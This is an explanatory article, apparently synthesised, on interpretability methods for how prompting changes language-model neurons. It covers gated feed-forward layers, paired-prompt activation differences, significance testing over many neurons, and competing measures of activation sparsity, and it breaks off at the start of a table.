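# Activation sparsity and neuron ablation as explanations of how prompting changes language models

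## What is a neuron in a language model, and what can a prompt change about it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. After that, users steer the model through the prompt, the text they give it. Asking for intermediate steps or showing solved examples can considerably change how often the model answers correctly. Several research groups have tried to explain such effects by studying neurons, the small units inside the network. They record which neurons respond more strongly under one prompt than under another, measure how far the activity is concentrated in a few of them (activation sparsity), and switch neurons off to see whether the behaviour persists (ablation). How much this evidence can establish depends on what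 a neuron is and how a prompt can affect it.

### One token's path through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. An example prompt is "A shelf holds 12 books. Ana takes 5 and brings back 2. How many books are on the shelf?" The vector for the question mark at first contains only information about a question mark. The model uses the final version of this vector to predict the next token, so information about the 12, the 5 and the 2 must be added to it before then.

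Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this path in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Within a block, two kinds of layer take turns. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The feed-forward layer (many papers say MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. For block $i$,

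$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \text{attention}_i + \text{feed-forward}_i$$

After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

### The feed-forward layer, plain and gated

In its original form the feed-forward layer has two matrices. The first expands the token's vector into a longer one, a simple function then acts on each entry of the longer vector, and the second matrix brings the result back to the original length. Each entry of that long intermediate vector is a neuron, and the number it takes at one token is its activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that appears in many of these studies, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 feed-forward layers. Written out neuron by neuron, the layer is a sum:

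$$\text{FF}(z)=\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = f(k_j\cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the vector that reaches the layer, $k_j$ holds the neuron's input weights and $v_j$ is its output vector. Training fixes $k_j$ and $v_j$, so only the activation $a_j$ depends on the text. The function $f$ was traditionally ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron of this kind responds to one direction in the stream, and its activation sets how far it moves the stream in one other direction. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed a popular interpretation of the sum, in which $k_j$ matches a pattern in the text and $v_j$ stores the tokens likely to follow that pattern. *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought* (Rai and Yao, 2024) uses the word "neuron" only for $v_j$ and calls $a_j$ its coefficient, but the arithmetic is the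 same.

Most current models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced under the name SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that have it. The sum over $a_j v_j$ stays as it was, but each neuron now has two sets of input weights, a gate $g_j$ and an up-projection $u_j$:

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j\cdot z)\times(u_j\cdot z), \qquad \text{SiLU}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

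SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged, reduces large negative ones to almost zero, and dips slightly below zero in between. At the same parameter count, Shazeer's gated layer predicted missing text a little better than the ReLU one (log-perplexity 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood.

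The gate changes what an activation means, which affects how to count active neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If the gate's input is 3 and the up-projection gives 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the up-projection gives −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts as much of its output vector as it added in the first case. They also note that flipping the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ reverses the sign of every activation of that neuron but leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the sign alone is an arbitrary result of training. Exact zeros, which are common with ReLU, also almost never occur in gated neurons.

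Some prompting studies still define activation as if the layers had no gate, as was the case in older models. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, count a neuron as activated when its value exceeds zero. Their formula has no separate gate, although the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they study are all gated. If they used the full product as the neuron's value, they left out neurons with strongly negative values. If they used the gate's output alone, they ignored the other factor in the product.

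### Neurons and coordinates of the residual stream

Researchers use "neuron" in different senses. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), uses it for a single dimension of any component's output. This includes the coordinates of the residual stream, which differ in kind from the entries inside the feed-forward layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues argued that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to compensate, and get a model that behaves identically. An individual coordinate of the stream therefore has no built-in meaning. This doesn't hold inside the feed-forward layer, because the activation function there acts on each entry separately and a rotation would change its result.

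Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a trained model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates took extreme values. When they trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and the models performed about as well. They suspect that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, causes the extreme values, which they regard as a side effect that the model can do without.

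The choice of unit affects the results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that would preserve its choice between singular and plural verbs while all other units of the same kind were held at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller with feed-forward neurons than with coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, which share their axes with the residual stream. Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, studied role prompts in medicine using residual stream coordinates as their "neurons". They selected the coordinates whose average value differed most between two prompts. A coordinate that usually has extreme values could easily be selected this way, whatever it does for the role.

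### The kinds of prompt

The studies compare a handful of prompting strategies. For the question about the bookshelf, they might look like this:

| Prompt | Text that accompanies the question |
|---|---|
| Direct | "Give only the number." |
| Chain-of-thought, by instruction | "Let's think step by step." |
| Chain-of-thought, by worked example | "A bus carries 9 people and 4 get off. 9 − 4 = 5. The answer is 5." |
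| Role | "You are an experienced mathematics teacher." |
| Emotional | "Please get this right, my job depends on it." |
| Demonstration | "A jar holds 8 sweets and Tom eats 3. How many are left? 5." |

The categories overlap. A worked example that spells out its steps is also a demonstration, and most of the chain-of-thought studies use this form. Yang and colleagues put four such examples before each question, and Rai and Yao put eight. Liang and colleagues wrote ten medical roles, each with some background and guidance on how to behave, and compared them with one neutral sentence asking for "the most appropriate answer". The role prompts differ from the neutral one in length and content as well as role, and a neuron may respond to any of these differences. The study also included an irrelevant prompt, "This is a sentence.", which helps to show how much any added text disturbs the model.

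### How a prompt reaches a neuron

The weights are the same under every prompt, so a prompt can change a neuron only by changing $z$, the neuron's input vector. A prompt can do this in two ways.

One way a prompt can change a neuron's activation is through attention to the prompt's tokens. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so adding "Let's think step by step" can change activations at the question's tokens only if it comes before the question.

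The other way a prompt can change a neuron's activation is through the text that the model generates. Once the model has written "12 − 5 = 7", later tokens can attend to the 7 as they can to any other earlier token. When a model given a chain-of-thought prompt states its final answer, it is therefore working from a different text than a model given a direct prompt. Differences in neuron activation at that point combine the effects of the instruction and the written steps.

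Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, gave the attention route an exact form. Let $A(q)$ be the output of attention at token $q$ without the prompt, $A(C,q)$ the output with prompt $C$ in place, and $\delta$ the difference between them. Let $W$ be the first feed-forward matrix, whose rows are the $k_j$. Now define

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(q)^{T}}{\lVert A(q)\rVert^{2}}$$

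Multiplying out gives $(W+\Delta W)A(q) = W\!A(C,q)$, so removing the prompt and adding $\Delta W$ to the weights would give the same result as keeping the prompt. Dherin and colleagues offer this as a mathematical equivalence; the model's weights do not actually change. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, to later blocks and to the normalisation steps of real transformers, for one step of generation at a time. The equivalent weight change differs from one token to the next, so a prompt is not equivalent to a single edit of the model.

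Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, so it cannot explain why one prompt helps and another is useless. It does show that, in this simplified setting, nearly any change of prompt will move nearly every neuron's input at least slightly. The input to neuron $j$ shifts by $k_j\cdot\delta$, and in a space of thousands of dimensions that product is almost never exactly zero.

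### Why look inside, and the case for not bothering

Much of the evidence about prompts comes from varying them and comparing the model's answers. Rai and Yao repeated several such experiments on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using grade-school word problems. The model solved 16.83% of them when the prompt contained ordinary worked examples. Removing the equations from the examples lowered this to 12.58%, while replacing the correct results with wrong numbers left it at 16.45%. The presence of equations therefore matters much more than their correctness. Rai and Yao object that such experiments don't show how the model processes the prompt. The drop would be expected if the equations activate arithmetic neurons that would otherwise stay inactive, but also if they only supply a format to copy, which leads the model to write out the steps that get it to the answer.

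Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, think this way of talking undervalues prompt experiments. They distinguish prompt engineering, which searches for the wording that scores best, from prompt science, which varies prompts systematically to test falsifiable claims. They argue that a prompt is as much a causal intervention as switching off a neuron, but acts at the input. They borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, by what procedure, and in what physical parts. Prompting is strongest at the first level, work on neurons is strongest at the last, and both contribute to the middle one. In one of their examples, a model was tested on ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. It managed the shifts that are common on the internet (1, 3 and 13) but did far worse on others, which suggests the influence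 of its training data without any examination of its internals. They add that prompting first revealed chain-of-thought reasoning, which developers later trained into models such as DeepSeek-R1.

Holtzman and Tan have a good case on causation. Someone who changes one sentence of a prompt and holds everything else fixed knows what caused the change in accuracy, whereas recording neurons doesn't establish the cause. Cleverer prompts could also help with the puzzle about equations, for instance by supplying the written steps ready-made. But no prompt experiment can identify which internal parts of the model produce the effect, and Holtzman and Tan accept that the two approaches are complementary. A study of neurons is worth doing only if it identifies the parts that link the prompt to the change in accuracy.

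### Three claims

In a neuron explanation of a prompt, the prompt changes the neuron, and the changed neuron changes the answer. This explanation contains three separate claims, but papers in this area often present evidence for one part as if it supported the whole.

The first claim is that the prompt changes the neuron, meaning that the neuron's activation differs between two prompts for the same question. Recording activations is enough to show this. But almost any new text shifts almost every neuron's input, so a difference matters only if it is large and consistent. Yang and colleagues provide this kind of evidence with their neuron counts, and they acknowledge in their limitations that their evidence is suggestive and does not prove cause.

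The second claim is that the model's performance depends on the neuron. This does not follow from the first claim. Sajjad and colleagues' survey notes that methods for finding what a neuron has learned do not inherently show its importance to the model's performance. Researchers test for that importance with ablation, replacing the neuron's activation with zero or an average and checking whether performance falls.

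Only the third claim, that the change in the neuron produces the change in behaviour, would explain the prompt's effect. Researchers can test it by running the model under one prompt while holding the neuron at the value it had under the other. If the advantage of chain-of-thought shrinks when certain neurons keep their direct-prompt values, the change in those neurons contributed to that advantage.

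The first two claims can both be true while the third is false. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems under a direct prompt and 60% under a chain-of-thought prompt, and suppose a group of digit-related neurons is more active in the second case because there are more digits on the page. Setting these neurons to zero under both prompts lowers the scores to 20% and 40%. The prompt changed the neurons and the model needs them, but the gap is still 20 points, so the chain-of-thought prompt must improve the answers some other way, at least while the neurons are off. Liang and colleagues ran a related check in their study of medical roles by disabling the units selected for one role while the model was playing another. This did about as much damage as when the roles matched, which suggests that those units contribute the same thing under every role.

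## How is the change a prompt causes in each neuron measured?

Researchers measure the change a prompt causes in a neuron by recording the neuron's activity under two prompts and taking the difference. The size of the difference, and even its sign, can depend on which prompts they pair, which token they choose and how they combine results from hundreds of questions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, describe this procedure in detail for prompts whose solved examples follow a false rule. They used Qwen3-4B Base, a small open model with gated feed-forward layers.

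### Pairing the prompts and choosing a token

Researchers first give a model the same question under two prompts that differ as little as possible. Li and colleagues paired a full prompt, which contained a statement of the false rule, several solved examples and a question, with the same prompt minus the examples. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked models to rate a text with and without a description of the person whose rating they should predict. Pairing helps because a neuron's activation varies a great deal from question to question. If it is 1 on one question and 6 on another, a shift of 0.3 between prompts is hard to see in a separate average for each prompt but easy to see in the differences on each question.

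A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so the researchers must also choose where to record it. The last input token is a natural choice because the whole prompt can influence it and the model predicts the start of its answer from it. But in Li and colleagues' study, each question has a true answer and an answer that the false rule gives, and the two may start the same way. If they are 24 and 21, and the model writes numbers one digit at a time, they don't differ until the second digit. Li and colleagues therefore added the shared beginning to both prompts and recorded every neuron just before the answers diverge.

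Averaging over all tokens is simpler but can show a difference when the neuron's response hasn't changed. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 at one token of a 20-token question and 0 at the rest has an average of 0.5. If an 80-token role description is added before the question, and the neuron stays at 0 throughout the description and responds to the question as before, its average falls to 0.1. Liang and colleagues selected their role-sensitive units from averages of this kind, although their role prompts and their neutral prompt differ in length. It is safer to subtract the activations at each token of the question, which occurs in both prompts, and then average the differences. That average can still hide a change if the neuron's activation rises at one token and falls at another.

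### From differences to a ranking

For neuron $j$ and question $i$, let $\Delta a_{ij}$ be the activation under the prompt of interest minus the activation under the paired prompt. Three statistics summarise these differences over $n$ questions:

$$\bar\Delta_j=\frac1n\sum_i\Delta a_{ij},\qquad S_j=\frac{\bar\Delta_j}{\mathrm{sd}_i(\Delta a_{ij})}$$

$$C_j=\max\big(\text{share of questions with }\Delta a_{ij}>0,\ \text{share with }\Delta a_{ij}<0\big)$$

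The mean change in neuron $j$ across questions is $\bar\Delta_j$. The standardised change, $S_j$, divides this mean by the standard deviation of the differences, so a small shift that recurs on every question can score higher than a large one that varies between questions. Sign consistency, $C_j$, is 1 if the neuron always moves in the same direction and about 0.5 if it rises and falls equally often.

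None of these statistics takes into account what the neuron does to the output. For that, Li and colleagues calculated direct attribution, the part of the change in an output score that the neuron adds straight to the final layer:

$$O_j=\frac1n\sum_i \Delta a_{ij}\,(v_j\cdot d_i),\qquad d_i=w_{\text{correct}}-w_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the neuron's output vector, and the two $w$ vectors hold the weights that turn the residual stream into the logits of the correct and the wrong answer. The dot product is how much one unit of activation adds to the correct answer's lead over the wrong answer. The table below applies the formulas to two imaginary neurons and five questions, with the same dot product for every question to keep the arithmetic simple.

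| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Change on each question | +10.4, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | +0.2, +0.3, +0.2, +0.4, +0.4 |
| Mean change | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Standardised change | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Sign consistency | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Dot product with answer direction | 0.01 | −0.5 |
| Direct attribution | +0.02 | −0.15 |

Neuron A changes more than neuron B but has a smaller direct effect on the answer. Its activation rises by 2.0 on average, but its output vector is nearly at right angles to the answer direction, so it adds only 0.02 to the correct answer's lead. Neuron B's activation rises by only 0.3 but reduces that lead by 0.15. Neuron A's positive mean comes entirely from one question. On the other four, its activation fell slightly. Because $C_j$ uses the more common direction, neuron A scores 0.8 for falling even though its mean change is positive.

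Li and colleagues kept neurons with a positive $S_j$, a $C_j$ of at least 0.60 and an $O_j$ that favoured the false rule's answer, and ranked them by the product of $|O_j|$, $S_j$ and $C_j$. They searched only the last 12 of the model's 36 layers because direct attribution omits a neuron's effects through later layers, which could make up most of an early neuron's effect. The formula also omits the normalisation step before the final matrix, so $O_j$ is not an exact number of logits.

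The requirement that $S_j$ be positive is harder to justify, because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. A neuron fails this requirement if it favours the false answer through a fall in its activation. In an equivalent network with the neuron's signs flipped, the activation would rise and the neuron would pass, with the same $O_j$. Using the absolute value of $S_j$ would avoid this problem.

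The neuron at the top of their ranking resembles neuron A. Its direct attribution is −1.03, against −0.04 for the runner-up, but its standardised change is only 0.14, so the standard deviation of its change is about seven times the mean. It moved in its more common direction on 60% of the questions. The runner-up has a standardised change of 0.41, so it responds more reliably to the examples but has a far smaller direct effect on the answer.

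Raw changes are also hard to compare between layers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gave six models the same texts or images under different instructions and compared the residual stream at the last input token. The relative change was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and grew to between 0.1 and 1 near the top. Ranking neurons by mean change alone will therefore probably favour those in late layers. A shift that was the same for every text or image accounted for the largest share of the change that the paper could explain. This gives some support for averaging over questions, though the paper studied the residual stream and not feed-forward neurons.

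### What counts as an active neuron

Many studies classify each activation as "active" or "inactive" before comparing prompts. Yang and colleagues counted every neuron with an activation above zero. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoX*, a test in which models must decode some of the words in a question, rescaled activations from 0 to 10 and called a neuron highly activated if its value exceeded 7 at a token of the kind they were studying. Rai and Yao took the ten neurons with the largest activations in each layer, because a suitable threshold might differ between layers and even between neurons. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also chose ten, after trying values from 5 to 100.

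The choice decides which changes a study can detect. Suppose that in some layer the fixed threshold is 3 and a neuron needs an activation of about 6 to be among the ten largest:

| Change in activation | Above zero | Above the threshold of 3 | Among the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 to 0.01 | becomes active | stays inactive | stays inactive |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | stays active | stays inactive | stays inactive |
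| 2.9 to 3.1 | stays active | becomes active | stays inactive |
| 5.9 to 6.1 | stays active | stays active | becomes active |
| −6.0 to −1.0 | stays inactive | stays inactive | stays inactive |

Each definition counts a tiny change across its own cut-off but not much larger changes elsewhere. None of them counts the largest change in the table, from −6.0 to −1.0, although negative values matter just as much as positive ones in a gated layer.

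Each definition of an active neuron has a weakness. Counting everything above zero treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 6. A fixed threshold on rescaled values depends on the most extreme value in the sample. With a threshold of 0.7, a neuron needs an activation of 7 to count as active if activations run from 0 to 10, but it needs 70 if a single other neuron reaches 100. Taking the ten largest activations fixes the number of active neurons, so it cannot show that a prompt raises or lowers activity overall. A neuron can also drop out of the top ten only because another neuron's activation has risen.

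Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured the share of the top neurons under the persona prompt that are not among the top neurons without it. If each set has ten neurons and they have seven in common, the share is 0.3. But two neutral rewordings of the same prompt would also give a share above zero, so the persona prompt's share is hard to interpret without that baseline.

### Length, position and wording

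Li and colleagues removed the solved examples from the prompt, which also shortened it, moved the question earlier and removed the examples' formatting. They acknowledge that length and formatting may account for part of the differences they measured.

A token's position alone can affect a neuron's activity. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons whose activity depends more on a token's position than on which token it is. Some were active only at the first few positions, whatever the text. Researchers can control for this by padding the shorter prompt until the question's tokens occupy the same positions in both prompts.

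The choice of padding is less obvious. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that longer inputs lower accuracy even when the irrelevant tokens are hidden from the model's attention, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for tasks where the model only has to find a fact in the text. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, retrieved a four-digit code from 32,000 tokens of neutral filler with 96 to 99% accuracy. When Liu hid the same filler but kept the code and the question at their old positions, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54%. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that hidden tokens leave in the position numbering, because models never encounter such gaps in training.

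Some visible filler also lowers accuracy. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% when neutral text brought the input to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when blank space brought it to the same length. These experiments measured accuracy, not neurons, and many prompt pairs differ by far fewer tokens. Still, ordinary visible text seems the best choice for padding.

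Prompts of equal length can still differ in wording. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that replacing one object phrase with another changed GPT-2 Small's accuracy on a sentence-completion test by 85 percentage points. A neuron whose activation differs between two prompts could be responding to such a detail. Researchers can guard against this by writing several versions of each prompt and keeping only the neurons that change under all of them. Kamruzzaman and colleagues used three versions and averaged the results, which is a weaker safeguard because one unusual version can dominate an average. For solved examples, a more closely matched pair of prompts would keep the examples in both and change only the rule they follow, so that length, position and layout would be nearly identical.

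### Text that the model writes itself

The comparison becomes harder once the model starts to write, because the two prompts lead to different texts. Yang and colleagues averaged their neuron counts over all the tokens the model generated, so they compared worked solutions with what may have been only short answers. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also recorded only response tokens, so if a persona changes the model's rating from 2 to 4, some neurons that look specific to the persona may just be involved in writing a 4.

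Adding a few words to a text can considerably change a model's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. When three tokens associated with a supposed reasoning feature were inserted into 64-token texts that contained no reasoning, the feature's activation rose by an average of 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations, depending on the configuration. These figures are for features rather than neurons, and they count only the most effective insertion for each feature. However, a written solution contains many more than three such tokens, so its effect may be larger.

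Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring the same fixed text under both prompts. For the bookshelf question, they could add "12 − 5 = 7. 7 + 2 = 9. The answer is" to the direct and chain-of-thought prompts, and record the neurons' activations as the model processes these tokens. Any remaining difference comes from the prompt. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale when they added the shared beginning of the two answers.

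For chain-of-thought prompts, holding the text fixed removes the effect of the written steps, which may be the main way the prompt helps. A fuller design would record activations for all four combinations of the two prompts and two texts, a bare answer and a worked solution. Comparing the prompts on the same text measures the effect of the instruction, and comparing the texts under the same prompt measures the effect of the written steps. However, the direct prompt followed by a long solution is an unusual input, and some neurons may respond to the mismatch.

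### Searching among hundreds of thousands of neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons. If a researcher tests each one for a change at the usual 5% significance level, about 23,000 will show a significant change by chance even if the prompt has no consistent effect on any of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper also examines a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some of its activation patterns, averaged over tokens, still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

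The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the neurons selected. Both need a measure of the strength of the evidence, as distinct from the size of the effect. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which compares how responses differ between groups of prompts, reports them separately. For paired prompts, the test statistic is the standardised change multiplied by the square root of the number of questions, $S_j\sqrt{n}$, so even a small change becomes strong evidence with enough questions.

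On the 486 questions Li and colleagues used to rank neurons, the top neuron has a statistic of about 3.2 and the runner-up 9.0. The 12 layers they searched contain 116,736 neurons, and a Bonferroni correction for that number requires a statistic of roughly 5.1. The runner-up meets this threshold but the top neuron does not, and chance alone would produce more than 150 neurons with a statistic as large as the top neuron's. Li and colleagues state that their score is a ranking criterion, not a corrected significance test.

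Instead, they left 209 questions, each with a different false rule, out of the ranking and tested the selected neurons on those. This matters even when the prompt really does change every selected neuron, because neurons reach the top of a ranking partly by luck, and their changes usually shrink on new questions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a stricter version for a direction in the residual stream. The experimenters computed the direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts, froze it, and also tested it on 40 pairs written by another model, to rule out success that depended on habits of wording in the original set.

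Correction and held-out data protect against chance findings, but most of the changes a prompt causes are real. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, compared GPT-2 Medium's neurons on a Herman Melville story and an AI imitation of it, and found that 27,122 of 32,768 differed at the 5% level, compared with about 1,600 expected by chance. The paper gives conflicting figures for the largest effect, so its details deserve little weight, but the general pattern is expected. With enough questions, most of the small shifts caused by any change of text become statistically significant and reappear on held-out data.

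Testing whether a neuron's change differs from zero is therefore too easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, since some effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those in the random copy. Another baseline for prompts, which takes less computation, is the change between two rewordings of the same prompt. A neuron is worth investigating if the prompt of interest changes it clearly more than a rewording does.

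## What does activation sparsity measure?

Activation sparsity measures how much of a layer's activity at a token comes from a few neurons. Some prompting studies use it to summarise a whole layer in one number, as well as comparing neurons one at a time, which produces a long list of mostly small changes. Sparsity was easy to define in older models, but there are now several definitions, and which of two prompts produces sparser activity can depend on the definition.

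### From exact zeros to small values

In a ReLU layer, a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the output, so the model could skip it at that token without changing the result. Sparsity in such a layer is the share of activations that are zero. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured it in T5-Base, a Google language model with 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Before training, about half of the activations were zero, as expected with random weights. After training, only 2.7% were above zero on average, or about 83 neurons per layer at each token, although no term in the training objective rewarded sparsity.

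Gated layers produce almost no exact zeros. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (Ge, 2026) allows a direct comparison because its model uses gated and squared-ReLU neurons side by side. On the same text, 85.75% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, and practically none of the gated ones were.

Activity in gated layers is still very uneven. *Prox* shows that the activations in one layer of Qwen3-8B cluster sharply around zero. "Sparse" has therefore come to mean that many activations are small, so researchers have to decide which quantity to measure and what counts as small. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) point out that a neuron with a small gate output can still matter if its up-projection is large. When they kept only 15% of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B at each token, choosing them by the up-projection gave an average accuracy 9.8 percentage points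 higher than choosing them by the gate. A sparsity figure computed from gate outputs alone can therefore miss neurons that contribute a lot.

### The formulas, and two vectors they disagree about

Let $a_1,\dots,a_d$ be the activations of a layer's $d$ neurons at one token. Two of the measures count neurons:

$$B_\varepsilon=\frac{\#\{j:\lvert a_j\rvert\le\varepsilon\}}{d},\qquad N_+=\#\{j:a_j>0\}$$

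$B_\varepsilon$ is the share of neurons whose activation is no further from zero than a threshold $\varepsilon$, and $N_+$ is the number of neurons whose activation is above zero. With ReLU, $N_+$ is enough to measure sparsity. In a gated layer, $N_+$ depends on the arbitrary signs of the activations. $B_\varepsilon$ avoids this problem by using absolute values, but Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Sparsing Law* that it is hard to find one threshold that suits every layer.

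The other measures describe how unevenly the activity is spread, and need no threshold:

$$E_k=\frac{\sum_{j\in T_k}a_j^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},\qquad \text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt d-\sum_j\lvert a_j\rvert\big/\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}{\sqrt d-1}$$

$$\text{Effective rank}=\frac1d\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{a_j^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

Top-k energy, $E_k$, is the share of the summed squared activations that comes from $T_k$, the k% of neurons with the largest absolute activations. Hoyer sparsity is 0 if all activations are the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. Effective rank falls as activations become sparser, from 1 for perfectly even activity to $1/d$ for a single active neuron.

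For example, in a layer with four neurons, one prompt might produce the activations u = (4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and another might produce v = (2, 2, 0, 0).

| Measure | u | v | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number above zero | 4 | 2 | v |
| Number above 0.2 | 1 | 2 | u |
| Top-25% energy | 0.998 | 0.5 | u |
| Top-50% energy | 0.999 | 1 | v |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.93 | 0.59 | u |
| Effective rank | 0.25 | 0.5 | u |

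Vector v is sparser when we count activations above zero, but u is sparser when the threshold is raised to 0.2. The ranking by top-k energy also reverses between k = 25% and k = 50%. Nearly all of u's activation is on one neuron, while v has more inactive neurons. A study that reports only one measure of sparsity may be describing either property.

The number of activations above a threshold also depends on their overall scale. If a prompt tripled every activation in u, the number above 0.2 would rise from one to four, while the other measures in the table would stay the same. A prompt that only makes a layer's activations larger could therefore appear to make the layer use more neurons.

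*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six properties that a good one should have. Only the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, had all six. With the absolute activations sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^d(2j-d-1)\,\lvert a\rvert_{(j)}}{d\sum_{j=1}^d\lvert a\rvert_{(j)}}$$

Hoyer sparsity failed only the cloning criterion, which requires that joining a vector to a copy of itself leave its sparsity unchanged. For the vector u, cloning lowers Hoyer sparsity from 0.93 to 0.72, whereas the Gini index stays at 0.68. This doesn't affect a comparison of two prompts in one layer, where the number of neurons is fixed, but it complicates comparisons between models of different widths.

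"Effective rank" has a second meaning. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula above, which applies to a single vector. Other work applies a similar formula to the singular values of a whole matrix with one row per token, which measures how many independent directions the activity takes over many tokens. If four tokens each activate a different single neuron, the matrix has the highest possible effective rank, even though each token's activity is as sparse as possible. The effective rank is the lowest possible if all four tokens produce (1, 1, 1, 1), even though every neuron is active.

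Jin and colleagues also compute their measures on the final residual stream vector, not on feed-forward neurons. The stream's axes are largely arbitrary, and rotating them could turn (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 2, 2, 2), which would lower the Hoyer sparsity from 1 to 0. Their finding that the vector becomes sparser on harder tasks is therefore not directly about neurons.

### How many activations can a model do without?

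Unlike these formulas, functional sparsity takes the model's performance into account. To measure it, researchers set the smallest activations to zero at every token and see how many they can remove before the model gets worse.

Luo and colleagues rank neurons by the size of what they add to the layer's output, $\lVert a_jv_j\rVert$, where $v_j$ is the neuron's output vector. They remove a set $D$ of the smallest contributors, chosen so that the relative error

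$$\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{j\in D}a_jv_j\big\rVert}{\big\lVert\sum_j a_jv_j\big\rVert}$$

is the same in every layer. They then raise that error until perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, has gone up by 1%. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, this left 61% fewer active neurons than a count of non-zero activations, so even the share of exact zeros understates how many neurons a model can skip. The size of the permitted loss matters. When Luo and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by 10%, scores on commonsense tests fell by about half a point on average, but reading comprehension fell by 3.6 points.

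Critical sparsity sets the limit by accuracy instead. It is the largest share of activations that researchers can remove while the model loses at most 1% of its accuracy. The usual procedure is a top-p rule: at each token, keep the fewest activations whose absolute values add up to a fraction p of the layer's total, and set the others to zero. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps one neuron of u (4 out of a total of 4.3) and two of v. Lowering p removes more activations, and the researcher notes where accuracy drops too far. Thirteen pretrained models, all gated, gave these averages over a range of tasks:

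| Family | Critical sparsity by number of parameters |
|---|---|
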